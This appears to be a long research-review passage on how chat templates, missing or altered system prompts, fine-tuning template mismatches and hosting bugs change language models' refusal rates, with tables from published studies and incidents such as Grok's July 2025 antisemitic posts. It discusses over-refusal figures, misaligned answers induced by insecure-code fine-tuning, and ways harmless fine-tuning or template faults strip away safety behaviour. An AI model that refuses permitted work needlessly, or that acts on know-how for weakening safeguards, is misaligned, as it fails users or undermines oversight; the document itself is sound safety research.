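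This may help explain why, in the trailing-space results, only 1% of Llama 1's answers in the default template lacked a refusal phrase, even though Llama 1 is a base model. The scoring probably contributed too, since the list of refusal phrases includes common ones such as "As an" and "I do not".

Most likely, chat training strengthens an existing tendency to refuse and ties it more closely to particular tokens. If so, a faulty template would usually weaken refusal without removing it, which is what most of the template tests showed.

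### Duplicated start tokens

Some common faults at the edges of the prompt seem not to have been tested for their effect on safety. Hugging Face warns that duplicated special tokens, such as a second start-of-text token, can make a model perform worse, but there seems to be no published test of whether they change how often it refuses.

An extra space at the start of Vicuna's template changed nothing, which is a weak reason to expect a duplicated start token to have a small effect. But a start token is a special marker, and models differ in how much they depend on such markers. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the start and end tokens from Qwen 2.5 3B's template, its harmful-response rate nearly doubled. That test removed tokens instead of duplicating them, so even the direction of the effect of duplication is uncertain.

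### Empty and missing thinking markers

Reasoning models write out their thinking between a pair of markers before they answer. Some models' templates supply the opening marker, or an empty pair if the deployer has turned thinking off. An error in these markers occurs in the same place as the trailing space, right before the model starts to write.

An empty thinking block mostly increased measured safety. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind ChatBug, forced DeepSeek's R1 models to begin with one. It used 310 harmful requests from the StrongReject set and 250 disguised ones from the WildJailbreak set, and scored the responses with Llama Guard. The table gives harmful-response rates for four of the six models.

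| Model | StrongReject, normal thinking | StrongReject, empty block | WildJailbreak, normal thinking | WildJailbreak, empty block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1.5B | 80.8% | 4.8% | 51.2% | 7.2% |
| R1 7B | 63.6% | 0.3% | 50.4% | 10.8% |
| R1 8B | 53.4% | 0.3% | 51.2% | 3.2% |
| R1 70B | 44.7% | 0.3% | 32.8% | 1.2% |

These scores cover the thinking as well as the answer, so part of the drop comes from having no thinking left to judge. When Jiang and colleagues scored the two parts separately in normal runs on StrongReject, 22.4% of responses combined harmful thinking with a harmless answer. But 36.5% contained a harmful answer, a much higher share than for any model with an empty thinking block, so the answers must also have become safer.

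Other models can react differently. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared four open reasoning models with thinking on and off, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. With thinking on, Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Phi-4 tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more often. A deployer who accidentally turned thinking off would therefore likely see more refusals from Qwen3 and fewer from gpt-oss. Most requests would have the same outcome either way, as 70% to 97% did in these tests.

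Refusal in these models also seems to depend on what happens before the visible thinking. A simple classifier could predict from the internal values at the first thinking token whether the final answer would be a refusal, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the thinking. Ri and colleagues found that the signal was weak through most of the input and rose sharply near its end. But they excluded the template's fixed text from that comparison, so it doesn't show that the assistant header carries the signal.

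Neither paper tested a missing marker, which is a different fault from an empty block. Its best-known effect is on quality. If the software can't find the closing marker, it may show the thinking to the user as part of the answer. This could also affect safety, because *SafeChain* scored thinking and answers separately and found that a harmless answer can follow harmful thinking. Nobody seems to have measured how often users see such text.

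When the whole template is missing, a reasoning model can fail in the same way as an older chat model. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives examples in which STAR-1, a reasoning model with extra safety training, refuses harmful requests in its usual template but complies without it. These examples were chosen to show the need for a new training method, so they establish that the failure happens but not how often.

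## Fine-tuning with one template and serving with another

Most of the tests so far changed only the model's input, not its weights. Many deployers also fine-tune a chat model on their own data, and they choose a template twice, once for the training examples and once for serving (running the model for users). The usual advice is to use the same template both times, because a model tends to do its task best on input that looks like its training data. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that a model fine-tuned and served with the same template can lose much of its refusal behaviour, and that some mismatches preserve it.

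### Harmless training data can weaken refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even if the data contains nothing harmful and the template never changes. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that harmful-response rates rose in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B after one pass of training on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The researchers used the same system prompt before and after training, so a changed prompt can't explain the rise.

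| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Lyu and colleagues pointed out that Alpaca was a weak choice of training data. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on it, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 83% to 26%. A deployer would be unlikely to keep such a model, so the researchers used training data that made their models better at some task.

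Newer models lose refusals too. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on a range of harmless datasets. Average compliance rates on three sets of harmful requests rose from under 5% to between 19% and 31%. The increase depended heavily on the dataset. Llama 3's rate on AdvBench was 0.8% after training on news classification and 1.7% after competition maths, but 85.6% after OpenHermes, a collection of general instructions. *DataRx* (2026), which covers Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk of training for a single task because they used models with strong initial safety and low learning rates, which make each training step change the weights less.

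The loss seems to come mainly from learning new content. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a model trained on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions ended up much less harmful than one trained on the human-written answers. Both models were trained with the same procedure, so the procedure alone can't explain most of the damage.

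### One model under five templates

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, with five different templates.

| Template | What surrounds the maths problem |
|---|---|
| Plain text | "Question:" before it and "Answer:" after it, with no chat markers |
| Alpaca text | A sentence introducing a task, then headings for the instruction and the response, with no chat markers |
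| Chat markers | Llama 2's own tags for a user's turn |
| Chat markers and Alpaca text | The Alpaca wording inside Llama 2's tags |
| Chat markers and safety prompt | Llama 2's tags, with Meta's safety prompt before the problem |

They then tested each of the five fine-tuned models under all five templates, giving 25 combinations. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

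The safety test used DirectHarm4, a new set of 400 direct requests, with 100 each about malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. These subjects were chosen because fine-tuned models often failed on them. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful. This is a stricter standard than in tests that count every answer without a refusal as harmful.

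A model fine-tuned with chat markers alone gave harmful answers to 1.08% of requests, or about 4 in 400, when it was served with chat markers and the safety prompt. Without the safety prompt, the rate was 11.00%. With a plain-text template, which has no chat markers, it was 34.08%. The weights were the same under each serving template. The standard deviation across the three training runs was at most 3.3 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain these gaps.

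The deployer might not notice the worst of these cases. The original Llama 2 solved 20.3% of the maths problems with chat markers. After fine-tuning, it solved 33.4% with the same markers and 25.1% in plain text. Someone who checked only whether fine-tuning had helped would see that even 25.1% was an improvement and could easily stop there.

A safety test can also miss the problem if it uses the wrong requests. When both training and serving used chat markers, the model's rate was 11.00% on DirectHarm4 but only 0.26% on AdvBench. A deployer who ran AdvBench alone would conclude that fine-tuning had done almost no harm.

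### Why training with the safety prompt backfired

Including the safety prompt in every training example and keeping it when serving was one of the worst choices in Lyu and colleagues' tests. The table gives harmful-response rates on DirectHarm4 for the three serving templates with chat markers.

| Template in fine-tuning | Served with chat markers | Served with chat markers and Alpaca text | Served with chat markers and safety prompt |
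|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Plain text | 7.83% | 9.42% | 0.42% |
| Alpaca text | 4.92% | 11.00% | 0.08% |
| Chat markers | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Chat markers and Alpaca text | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Chat markers and safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

With the safety prompt used in both training and serving, the rate rose from zero to 18.08%. With the prompt used only for serving, the rate was 1.08%, though the maths score was somewhat lower, at 30.0% instead of 33.5%. Lyu and colleagues call this rule of fine-tuning without a safety prompt and then serving with one "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

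The model fine-tuned with the safety prompt gave harmful answers 6.83% of the time when served with chat markers alone. Adding the safety prompt, an instruction to avoid harm, nearly tripled that rate.

Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism well. One plausible explanation is that GSM8K contains no harmful requests or refusals, so a model trained with the safety prompt before every problem repeatedly learns to follow that prompt with a direct answer. If the prompt is absent from training, its earlier connection with refusal stays mostly intact.

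The effect also occurred with templates that don't use Meta's wording. One of them, Self-Reminder, puts safety instructions both before and after the question. The rate was 21.50% when the model was trained and served with Self-Reminder, but 0.17% when it was trained with plain chat markers and served with Self-Reminder. For a template that shows the model an example of a refusal before the question, the corresponding rates were 27.58% and 0.42%.

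Switching to a different safety prompt after training only partly solved the problem. The model trained with Meta's prompt still gave harmful answers to 6.92% of requests when served with Self-Reminder. Stopping training early also worked less well than Pure Tuning, Safe Testing. When the same template was used for training and serving, harmful answers generally increased along with the maths score, whereas under that rule they stayed rare throughout.

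### When a mismatch helps and when it harms

In ChatBug, removing the chat markers made every model less safe, which seems to contradict a rule that recommends serving a model with a different template from the one used to fine-tune it. The grid of template pairs includes some mismatches that reduce safety and others that improve it. Let *h*(*t*, *s*) be the harmful-response rate of a model fine-tuned with template *t* and served with template *s*.

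Fine-tuning reduces refusal most under the template used for training. In each column of the table above, the serving template *s* is fixed and the training template *t* varies, and the rate is highest where *t* = *s*. For example, among models served with the safety prompt, the one trained with that prompt was by far the least safe.

If *t* stays fixed and *s* varies, the result also depends on how well the model refused in *s* before fine-tuning. Meta trained Llama 2 to refuse in its chat format, and the original model was much safer in that format than in plain text. The four fine-tuned cases below reflect both influences.

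| Template in fine-tuning | Served as plain text | Served with chat markers |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.75% | 2.75% |
| Plain text | 40.08% | 7.83% |
| Chat markers | 34.08% | 11.00% |

A model fine-tuned in plain text became safer when served with chat markers. Its rate of harmful responses fell from 40.08% to 7.83%, because the markers took it out of the format in which fine-tuning had weakened refusal and returned it to the one Meta had used in training. A model fine-tuned with chat markers became less safe without them, and its rate rose from 11.00% to 34.08%. This was still slightly below the 40.08% for the model fine-tuned and served in plain text, so leaving the fine-tuning format helped a little, but leaving the format of the original safety training did much more harm.

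A deployer therefore can't judge a mismatch by its size. A mismatch can reduce safety, as when an inference engine drops the chat markers, or improve it, as when the deployer adds a safety prompt that wasn't used in fine-tuning. Using the same template for both stages doesn't guarantee safety either. Other researchers had trained and tested Llama 2 Chat with the Alpaca text and no chat markers, and in Lyu and colleagues' grid, the model gave harmful answers to 57.50% of requests under that setup.

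A mismatch can also make the model lose some of the skill it learned in fine-tuning. The model fine-tuned in plain text gave almost no harmful answers with chat markers and the safety prompt, but it solved only 23.8% of the maths problems in that format. The model fine-tuned with chat markers solved 30.0%. Fine-tuning with the chat markers but without the safety prompt was therefore a reasonable compromise for Llama 2.

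Unlike a bare request, the plain-text template still labels the question and the answer. This may partly explain why the original Llama 2 gave harmful answers to only 0.19% of AdvBench requests in plain text, a far smaller share than for the bare requests in ChatBug, though the two tests used different judges.

### A rule that depends on one prompt

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B, and with Llama 2 fine-tuned on two other datasets. The first, ChatDoctor, contains 100,000 real conversations between patients and doctors. The second consists of 600,000 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of questions with reasoning written by OpenAI's models. All the rates below are for DirectHarm4, and chat markers were present in every case.

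| Model and training data | No fine-tuning, served with safety prompt | Prompt in training and serving | Prompt in serving only | No safety prompt at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 0.00% | 18.08% | 1.08% | 11.00% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.75% | 27.00% | 4.50% | 22.75% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 4.50% | 48.00% | 19.00% | 77.25% |
| Llama 2 7B, OpenOrca | 0.75% | 21.50% | 2.50% | 36.25% |
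| Llama 2 7B, ChatDoctor | 1.05% | 3.75% | 1.50% | 3.05% |

Serving with a prompt that was absent from training was the safest of the three fine-tuned options in every row. Even then, Mistral gave harmful answers to nearly a fifth of the requests, about four times its rate before fine-tuning. The differences for ChatDoctor are small. The GPT-3.5, Mistral and OpenOrca figures each come from a single training run, because repeating the runs would have been expensive.

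The wider claim that models lose the most refusal behaviour when served in their training format is less consistent across these experiments. It held in all five when the serving template included the safety prompt. But when GPT-3.5 was served with chat markers alone, the version trained in that format was the safest of the three fine-tuned versions, at 22.75%, while the version trained with the safety prompt reached 36.25%.

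The rule also didn't always reduce performance. After training on OpenOrca without the safety prompt, Llama 2 answered 66.0% of the easier questions in ARC, a science test, when served with the prompt. The version trained with the prompt answered 53.0%. For GPT-3.5, the corresponding maths scores were 72.4% and 73.1%. But the original model already scored about 70%, so there was little reason to fine-tune it for this task.

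The last column of the table gives the rate when a deployer follows the rule during training but then forgets the prompt. The rate rises from 2.50% to 36.25% with OpenOrca and from 19.00% to 77.25% with Mistral. The prompt is part of the input, not the weights, so anyone who copies the model to another server has to copy the prompt separately. Whoever runs the model later sees only an optional setting, even if the person who fine-tuned it knew that its safety depends on the prompt. Defaults can also change. After releasing Llama 2, Meta removed this safety prompt from the defaults in its code to make the model more helpful.

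*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related method, BackdoorAlign, which has the same dependency. It adds refusal examples that all begin with a secret prefix, which the service then puts before every user's input. Eleven such examples were enough to bring safety close to its original level. But the method works only if the same provider controls the prefix during both training and serving, so it is a poor fit for open models that pass from one party to another.

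### Adding refusals to the training data

A more obvious remedy is to include harmful requests with refusals in the fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 such examples to GSM8K. When training and serving both used chat markers, the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 fell from 11.00% to 0.25%. When both used the safety prompt, it fell from 15.75% to 2.50% in a single training run.

The added examples were mostly short, direct requests, like those in DirectHarm4. To test whether the protection extended beyond such requests, the researchers wrote GSM-Danger, a set of 100 requests that each start as a maths problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving.

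| Template in fine-tuning and serving | Before fine-tuning | GSM8K only | GSM8K and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat markers in both | 4% | 22% | 14% |
| Safety prompt in both | 0% | 38% | 12% |
| Safety prompt in serving only | 0% | 5% | 4% |

The added refusals reduced the rates, but the first two models remained well above where they started. The safety prompt had a larger effect than the added refusals, provided it had been absent from training. Each result comes from a single run of 100 requests, so the difference between 5% and 4% is one answer, which is too small to be meaningful.

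*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reports weaker protection for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca data raised the model's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 refusals to the data cut the rate to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. The paper's explanation is that the original safety training included learning from human preferences, which example refusals can't be expected to replace.

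### Tests since 2024

No one seems to have published a repeat of the full template grid on newer models. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran the closest direct test of the rule in *Inoculation Prompting*, where they compared their own method with Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, which performed poorly. For example, they trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which the assistant always told the user that a proposed answer was right, then tried seven serving prompts warning that the user might be wrong. Even the best prompt only slightly reduced how often the model agreed with wrong answers.

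This limits the rule, but it concerns a different problem. Wichers and colleagues' training data directly taught the unwanted behaviour, while GSM8K merely contains no refusals. Two of their four main experiments started from a base model, which had no chat-format safety training for a prompt to restore. They also put the instruction in the user's message, not the system prompt. Their results suggest that a serving prompt can preserve behaviour that fine-tuning has left mostly intact, but is much weaker against behaviour the fine-tuning data teaches.

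Their own method reverses the rule, because the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour and the deployer removes that request before serving. For example, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with a system prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish. Without that prompt, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They argue that the prompt already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

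Both methods depend on a change of prompt between training and serving, so a deployer who mistakes that change for an error and makes the prompts match would undo the protection. The suppressed behaviour may also return under a prompt that nobody expected to trigger it. Tan and colleagues trained one model on insecure code with a prompt that described the model as malicious. A serving prompt that told it to write secure code could still bring out harmful answers to unrelated questions.

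Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Conditional misalignment* that the effects of fine-tuning can depend on whether the prompt resembles the training format. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary conversations mixed with insecure code, which made up 20% of the examples, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. In a normal chat format, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned (for example, giving malicious advice or expressing hostility to people). When a system prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, which resembled the code in the training data, the figure was 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, it rose from at most 2.1% to 31.2%.

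Because the model was fine-tuned on insecure code, this is only an analogy for harmless fine-tuning. But it shows that a safety test can miss damage if it uses a different format from the deployment. A company that fine-tunes a model to fill in forms, for instance, would need to send harmful test requests through the form template its customers will use, as well as through ordinary chat.

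## A system prompt that is missing or changed

Even a model that nobody has fine-tuned since its release can depend on a system prompt for safety behaviour. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, its code supplied a default system prompt that described "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and ruled out harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content. Meta also used a safety prompt in its published safety evaluations, so the results apply to the model and the prompt together.

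### Why Meta dropped Llama 2's default prompt

In tests by Lyu and colleagues, Llama 2 still refused most direct requests without the system prompt, though slightly fewer than with it. Huang and colleagues (2023) also got more harmful answers from Llama 2's chat models when they left out the system prompt, as they report in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*.

The prompt had a drawback, though. Users complained that Llama 2 refused questions it should have answered, and Meta cited overly broad instructions to be cautious as an example of what causes such refusals. Meta had reported a needless refusal rate of 0.05%, which *Llama We Doing This Again?*, an early commentary on the release, called "clearly very false". After an evaluation, Meta recommended no longer using the prompt by default and kept its text only as an example.

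That was a reasonable trade, and deployers who followed the new advice made no mistake. But people running "Llama 2" no longer all had the same setup. The file history in Protect AI's *meta-llama / Llama-2-7b-chat-hf* includes a change titled "Add chat template without default system prompt". The instructions for one repackaged copy put the safety prompt after the plain word "SYSTEM:", without the tags that Llama 2's format requires. In *Update the prompt template*, the user clayp proposed switching to Meta's format. Clayp also proposed removing the system message altogether, in *Further update with slight improvements to the prompt template*.

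Differences like these are hard to trace from the answers alone. A user on Hugging Face's forum reported that their own copy of Llama 2 answered differently from the company's hosted version. Someone suggested in reply that the setting for the default system prompt might matter.

### Safety as an optional setting

The French developer Mistral never made its safety prompt a default. Mistral's *Safe Prompt* describes a setting that developers can turn on in requests to the company's service. The service then adds a short instruction to avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content. The setting is off by default, according to Weaver's *Mistral*, the documentation of a chat application that supports the setting.

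The setting is part of Mistral's service, so a company that moves its application to its own copy of an open Mistral model has to add the instruction by hand. Mistral now advises developers to replace the setting with "custom guardrails", which let them choose categories of content to moderate and set a threshold for each.

A developer can also lose a safety setting after turning it on. Cohere, another company that sells access to its models, offers a strict mode that avoids all sensitive topics and a looser default mode that still rejects harmful suggestions. According to its documentation, requests with tools or documents always use the looser mode, whatever value the developer specified. Suppose a school chose the strict mode for a homework assistant and later connected the assistant to a set of textbooks. The pupils would then get the looser mode, even though the code still specified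 the strict one.

### How an instruction fails to reach the model

An application can also send a safety instruction that its template then discards. Templates handle system messages differently, and only some alert the deployer.

| What the template does | Example | What the model reads | What the deployer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the system message | Gemma 2 | nothing | an error |
| Merges it into the user's turn | Llama 2 | instruction and question | a normal answer |
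| Ignores it | Ollama's default for imported models | question only | a normal answer |

For example, a pharmacy's system prompt might read "Never suggest a dose for a child. Tell the parent to call the pharmacist." A parent asks how much cough syrup to give a three-year-old. The template has rules only for user and assistant messages, so it leaves out the system message. It then writes the user header, the question, an end-of-turn token and the assistant header.

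The model receives the same tokens as if the pharmacy had written no instruction. In the earlier notation, *T*(system, user) = *T*(user), so every possible answer *y* has the same probability with or without the instruction, and rewording the instruction can't help. The pharmacy may also miss the problem when it checks the application's log, because a log of the message list will include the instruction even though the token sequence does not.

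Merging the system message into the user's turn is harmless if the developer trained the model that way, as Meta did with Llama 2. Even then, the template can fail in unusual cases. An earlier version of Llama 2's template did not properly format a conversation with only a system message, because there was no user's turn to put it in.

Roles can also matter to safeguards outside the model. Microsoft says the content filters on its hosting service work better when they can distinguish system text, user text and the model's output. In the service's message-list interface, the filters check the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. An application that pastes its own instructions into the user's message therefore changes what the filters examine.

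### Grok in July 2025

Adding text to a system prompt can do damage, as can removing it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X that replies to users' posts. In July 2025 the account posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

xAI traced the posts to the software that prepares Grok's input. In the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to code upstream of the bot took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. It unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that xAI had meant to stop using. xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

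xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and ran ablations, tests that remove parts of the instructions to see which ones cause the behaviour. Willison (2025) quotes the three passages that xAI blamed: a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. None of these is an instruction to write hate speech, but a bot that matches the tone of an extremist post will write something extremist, and xAI said that the old code had made Grok susceptible to such posts.

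The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. xAI then paused the account's replies, though people could still talk to Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The company deleted the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the account's new system prompt.

This explanation comes from xAI alone, and other causes may have contributed. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to say that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek thought both the instructions and Grok's training had probably played a part. On 12 July, Musk wrote that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem because of "garbage" in the foundation model, as Maginative reported. His statement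 makes it hard to believe that the fault had nothing to do with the model. The old instructions may have triggered the posts while the training determined how bad they were, but outsiders could not repeat xAI's ablations to check.

The incident counts as an integration error because the wrong text reached a model whose weights had not changed. When a host or a small company drops a safety prompt, the model falls back on its training. Here the mistake was made by xAI, which had trained Grok, ran it and wrote its instructions, and the faulty update steered the model towards worse answers. A check that the usual safety instructions were present could still have passed. Grok's bad answers were public, so xAI knew about them within hours, whereas a homework assistant that gives bad answers in private chats could go on doing so for months.

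### An election test and two routes to Claude

Some people use a model without its usual system prompt because they don't use the product that supplies it. This possibility became part of a dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of how seven chatbots answered voters' questions. Its *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers 151,872 answers about 63 races.

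NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October's data, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. On voting questions, answers from Anthropic's Claude were wrong or outdated one time in three, those from Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and those from ChatGPT one in ten. For example, when asked about a district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

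Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active, because the testers did part of the research through the API (the interface developers use to connect their own software to the model). The testers replied that they had separately checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found them comparable.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible because the website and the API do differ. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company's apps start every conversation with a system prompt and that updates to it do not apply to the API. On the website, this prompt includes instructions on political neutrality, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The site also shows a banner that directs people with voting questions to a nonpartisan information service. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI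 Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Aciman said that Anthropic had recently changed the website's default instructions to improve its answers to requests for voting advice. That change would not have reached API users either.

But the two routes can have different safeguards and still produce the same errors. An instruction to be neutral won't correct a wrong registration deadline, though a web search might, so it matters whether the testers had search turned on. The banner could help a voter find the right date, but it doesn't change Claude's answer, so a tester who scored only the answers would record the same error on both routes.

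The testers' comparison is evidence against Anthropic's explanation, but not strong evidence. They ran it internally, and NPR gives no figures for it. Aciman said only that safeguards may have been inactive, which doesn't show that they would have prevented the errors. To settle the question, someone would have to give Claude the same prompts through the website and the API on the same day, and record when it searched the web and when the banner appeared. Outsiders can't recreate the website through the API, because Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats without web search.

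Meta had made a similar objection in 2024, when journalists tested Llama 2 and other models on election questions through APIs. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers and the public would use the Meta AI chatbot. When Meta put the same questions to that chatbot, most answers referred people to official sources. Proof News pointed out that developers build apps on these APIs, so voters may use the models without knowing it. An API test can therefore be a fair test of what those voters get, even if it is a poor guide to Meta's chatbot.

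A company's safeguards can also be off for part of its own internal traffic. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous biology, did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Constantin (2026) reported this in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing the company's own risk report.

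### What safety prompts add to recent models

Safety prompts still change how often recent models refuse, but much of the change is a general reluctance to answer. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 27B with a prompt for psychologically informed refusals. The test set, XSTest, has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that look unsafe, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The prompt raised the refusal rate from 59.0% to 78.5% on the unsafe requests (39 more refusals) and from 13.2% to 24.0% on the safe ones (27 more).

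A method called signal detection theory can separate better judgement from mere reluctance. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means that the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more readily, whatever the request. In the Qwen3.5 figures, adding the prompt raises *d*′ from about 1.3 to 1.5 and lowers *c* from 0.44 to −0.04, so the prompt mostly makes the model more likely to refuse any request, safe or unsafe.

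Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found the same pattern across 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. All 13 models refused more readily with the refusal prompts (average *c* of 0.30) than with the answering prompts (0.55). More specific instructions also made models refuse more, but did not reliably improve *d*′.

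Suppose a deployer's refusal prompt is replaced by one that only encourages direct answers. For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4, close to the average in these tests, the change in *c* would lower the refusal rate from about 82% to 74% for unsafe requests and from about 7% to 4% for safe ones. The unsafe requests that the model no longer refused wouldn't all get harmful answers, because Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals.

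The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt, and a good safety prompt can't make up for a model that is bad at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Among the open models, which all received the same 850 requests, *d*′, which measures this ability, ranged from 0.98 for a Llama 70B model trained on DeepSeek R1's output to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. Average *d*′ ranged only from 2.25 to 2.46 across the prompt priorities that differed significantly.

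These results are weaker evidence about a missing prompt, because the main statistical tests compared prompts with one another and left out the condition without one. They also provide little evidence about the strongest models, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests, and the set that all the models shared contained just eight unsafe requests. The scoring was also rough. A small judging model labelled the answers without seeing the requests, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 answers.

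Prompts may help more when the harm is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spread the parts of a harmful request through a long text, so a model had to combine them before the purpose became clear. A system prompt with an instruction to consider the harm of the combined information substantially improved safety in all three models tested, but its effect on harmless requests varied by model. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that prompts stressing safety made needless refusals worse, though the models did not refuse every request.

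Some developers now recommend system prompts to make models less cautious. Meta's suggested prompt for Llama 4, reproduced in *Suggested System Prompt*, is meant to reduce needless refusals and preachy language. If it works as intended, a deployer who leaves it out will get a model that refuses too much.

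## Kimi K2 and gpt-oss on other companies' servers

Besides reproducing the system prompt, a host that serves an open model has to apply the template, turn the model's output back into messages and keep the conversation history, often with software that the model's developer didn't write. Several of these steps went wrong at once when an engineer ran Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the vLLM engine. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the engineer describes finding the faults.

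### 218 working tool calls instead of 1,286

The failure appeared in tool calls, the structured text a model writes to request an action from the software around it. Suppose a user asks about the weather in Beijing, and the application offers a function called "get_weather" that takes a city name. The model writes the function's name and the argument "Beijing" in the format it learned in training. The engine must recognise this text as a tool call and pass it to the application, which runs the function and returns the result.

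The engineer used a test from Moonshot that sends 4,000 requests and counts the answers that end in a tool call. It also checks each call against the schema, the application's description of the arguments a function accepts.

| Setup | Answers ending in a tool call | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
| Moonshot's Turbo service | 1,301 | 1,301 | 0 |
| vLLM 0.11.0, before the fixes | 248 | 218 | 30 |
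| vLLM, after the fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

Before the fixes, vLLM produced 17% as many valid calls as Moonshot's standard service. But vLLM finished 3,997 of the 4,000 requests both before and after the fixes, so an operator who monitored only whether requests completed would have seen no difference.

### How a security fix removed the generation prompt

Besides making too few tool calls, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of writing a proper reply. To locate the cause, the engineer built the prompts outside vLLM, using the template function in Kimi's own tokenizer, and sent the finished text to vLLM's plain-text interface. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights and the engine were the same, so the problem had to be in how vLLM applied the template.

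Kimi's template function adds the generation prompt only if the caller sets the argument "add_generation_prompt". The function did not list this argument by name but accepted it through a catch-all for extra arguments. vLLM checked which arguments the function listed and discarded the rest without a warning. The prompt therefore ended right after the user's message.

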